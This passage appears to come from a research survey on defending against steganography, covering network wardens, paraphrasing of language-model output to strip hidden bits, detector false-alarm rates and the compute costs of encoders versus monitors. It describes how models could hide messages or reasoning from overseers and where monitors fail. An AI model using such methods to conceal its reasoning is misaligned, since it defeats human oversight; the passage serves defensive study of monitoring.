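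Network engineers also found ways to limit channels without recognising individual messages. The headers of internet packets contain unused bits and other places to hide data. A *normaliser* sets unused bits to zero and puts other fields into a standard form, whether or not a packet contains a hidden message. Handley, Paxson and Kreibich built one that could process 100,000 packets per second, which they describe in *Network Intrusion Detection* (2001). In the section "Normalization Tradeoffs", they explain that stricter normalisation needs more memory, slows traffic and interferes more with what the packets mean to the computers exchanging them.

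In *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens*, Fisk, Fisk and colleagues (2003) looked for a level of change that users would accept but hidden messages would not survive. Network protocols have written specifications that define what each field means, so a warden can completely remove some channels without breaking the connection. For images, how much a warden can change depends on what people notice. Text is harder still in one respect, because no specification lists which words in an essay matter.

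If a normaliser has fixed rules, a sender can try test messages until one gets through. In *Countering Adaptive Network Covert Communication with Dynamic Wardens*, Mazurczyk, Wendzel and colleagues (2018) designed a warden that changes its active rules at random from time to time, so a channel that was open during the test may be closed when the sender uses it. In their experiments, hidden transfers took longer to finish, and the warden used about as much processor time as one with fixed rules.

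An active warden may need to damage only a small part of a long message. *A square-root law for active wardens* (Li and Craver, 2011) shows that the number of errors needed to disrupt a channel without a secret key grows no faster than the square root of the cover's length. If 100 errors are enough for a cover of 10,000 elements, a cover of a million would need at most about 1,000, which lowers the share of damaged elements from 1% to 0.1%. Spreading the message over a longer cover therefore makes it less robust. The result doesn't apply to channels protected by a key.

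### Rewriting a model's text

Paraphrasing is the closest text equivalent of normalising. To test it, Roger and Greenblatt wrote programs that used language models to hide random bits in answers. In most tests, GPT-4 wrote the answers, the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrased them, and another program tried to recover the bits. They chose a weaker paraphraser because it should be unable to read a hidden message and preserve it.

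The capacity estimate is based on how often the whole message survived. For example, a 30-bit message that survives one time in 20 counts as about 1.2 bits. This method can underestimate capacity because it ignores messages that partly survive, but two other estimates gave similar results.

Some programs hid several bits per answer without noticeably reducing its quality. Once a paraphraser rewrote the answers, almost none of the programs could get more than two bits through, or about three bits per thousand characters. Reaching this limit required the paraphraser to keep only information relevant to the question, which is close to summarising, and a separate check to penalise odd-looking answers.

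At three bits per thousand characters, a 64-bit key would need about 21,000 characters, or roughly 3,500 words. Hidden reasoning would also be slow. Recording which of five cups hides a ball takes 2.3 bits, so each move would need about 130 words. To disrupt it, a paraphraser would have to rewrite the reasoning in stages, before the model reads it back, rather than only at the end.

Paraphrasing raised the price by about 5% in October 2023 and lengthened the wait for an answer by about 50%. It also reduced the quality score of answers to varied instructions by 8%. On maths questions, the paraphrased explanations kept nearly all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5-Turbo. Roger and Greenblatt expect paraphrasing to do little harm where a text's value lies in its ideas, and more where the exact wording matters, as in poetry.

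A weak paraphraser can't safely remake every choice. It may not know whether two steps in a computer program can swap places, or how to replace an unusual example with an equally good one. The packing problem that Schulz and colleagues used would probably be difficult for the same reason. A paraphraser could reword the model's account of the combinations it tried, but couldn't replace those combinations without redoing part of the search.

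Some messages also get through because the paraphraser doesn't recognise them. Suppose it and the receiver each spot an n-bit message with probability q, independently of each other. The message gets through if the receiver spots it and the paraphraser doesn't, so the capacity is about

n × q × (1 − q)

With 30 bits and a probability of one half, the result is 7.5 bits. The extra check for odd-looking answers reduces this risk by discouraging the most conspicuous messages.

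In these tests, neither the encoder nor the paraphraser was trained against the other. Roger and Greenblatt note that their programs could use tools and shared secrets that a model might lack, but that a future model might find methods people haven't thought of. The three-bit figure is therefore not a limit for every encoder.

Paraphrasing can also help detect hidden reasoning. If a model needs information hidden in its wording, rewording the text should make its answers worse. Roger and Greenblatt cite a 2023 study by Lanham and colleagues in which rewording had little effect on answers to maths and logic problems, and infer that the models were unlikely to be hiding reasoning there. Anwar and colleagues point out that this test misses hidden information that survives paraphrasing, which their comparison of two readers can still reveal.

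### When almost every text is innocent

The drawbacks of rewriting affect every text, even if hardly any contain a message. With a detector, most texts stay unchanged, but when messages are rare, most of its alerts will be wrong, as with images.

Suppose one text in 10,000 is stego, and a detector catches 90% of stego texts and raises false alarms on 1% of covers. Its P_e is 5.5%, better than most results for hand-designed image encoders. In a million texts, it would catch 90 of the 100 stego texts and flag 9,999 covers, so fewer than one alert in 100 would be correct. For half the alerts to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 11,000.

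Collecting evidence about each sender can help much more than a modest improvement in the detector. Consider a million senders who each write 100 texts, where 100 of the senders hide messages in ten of their texts. Stego texts are then ten times rarer than before. The watcher investigates anyone with at least eight flagged texts. If the detector's errors are independent, an innocent sender has about an eight in a million chance of being investigated, and a sender who hides messages has a 97% chance.

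Independence is a strong assumption. If one innocent writer in 1,000 has a style that triggers the detector half the time, the average false-alarm rate rises only from 1% to about 1.05%, but nearly all of those writers will have eight flagged texts.

| Method | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One text at a time | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 100 texts per sender, independent errors | 97 | 8 | 92% |
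| 100 texts per sender, with the unusual writers | 97 | About 1,000 | 9% |

More texts won't fix the last case, because the same false alarm recurs. The watcher needs examples of innocent writing in that style, or a different kind of detector. Rounding in ordinary software caused this kind of recurring false alarm in Fleshman's test.

A sender can also make pooling harder by using several accounts. A company that monitors its own model doesn't have this difficulty, because it knows which model wrote each text. However, a harmless habit of that model could trigger the same false alarm in millions of texts.

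### What each side pays

The most detailed figures come from Tang and colleagues' image experiments, in which training a detector took 100,000 steps with 100 images each, or ten million image presentations. Their encoder averaged 2.7 attempts per image at 0.4 bits per non-zero coefficient and never needed more than 11. Each attempt requires running the detector once, and every attempt after the first also requires computing a gradient. Counting only runs of the detector, the encoder could produce about two million images with the computation needed for one retraining.

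That comparison favours the encoder because it assumes that the sender already has a copy of the detector. A sender without one has to train a substitute, which takes about as much compute as the watcher's training. The comparison also leaves out that the watcher needs to retrain only once to check images from everyone who uses the same method. In the five-round game, a fresh detector recovered most of its accuracy each time, so the encoder's low-compute response did not give it a lasting advantage.

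Stronger attacks take much more computing time. Backpack needed 16 minutes per image against several detector designs, so one processor would take about 44 days to produce 4,000 stego images for training the next detector. The sender needs such a training set to simulate the next round in private, and a watcher needs one to train a fresh detector by reproducing the method.

Costs for text are harder to compare because the available figures measure different things.

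| Task | Side | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Teach a model a simple code (Roger and Greenblatt) | Searcher | 2,000 examples, with two failures in six runs |
| Teach a model to hide messages (Schulz and colleagues) | Searcher | 300 to 2,100 training steps |
| Teach a model hidden reasoning (Schulz and colleagues) | Searcher | 900 to 10,200 steps where it succeeded |
| Erase a learned channel (*Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*) | Blocker | About 7,000 ordinary examples |
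| Paraphrase GPT-4's answers (Roger and Greenblatt) | Blocker | 5% higher price and 50% more delay |

The figures of 2,000 and 7,000 examples come from different models and codes, so they don't show that erasing a channel takes 3.5 times as much effort as creating one. The searcher's figures also leave out the time people spent designing the codes.

Encoders that match a language model's probabilities need no training. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography*, the extra computing per token in several of them grows in proportion to the number of candidate tokens. The survey lists five detection methods suited to large language models, four of which require training. Training a detector doesn't help against an encoder that matches the probabilities exactly, so a blocker facing one would do better to rewrite the text.

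The largest gap in the figures is for models trained with rewards under a monitor. No study has kept retraining the monitor, so nobody knows how much computing each round would take or how many answers people would have to label. Nor has anyone measured the resources needed to repeatedly rewrite a long chain of thought while the model learns to work around the rewriter. A fair comparison would give both sides the same computing budget and report the detection error, the number of hidden bits that survive and the loss of useful work after every round.
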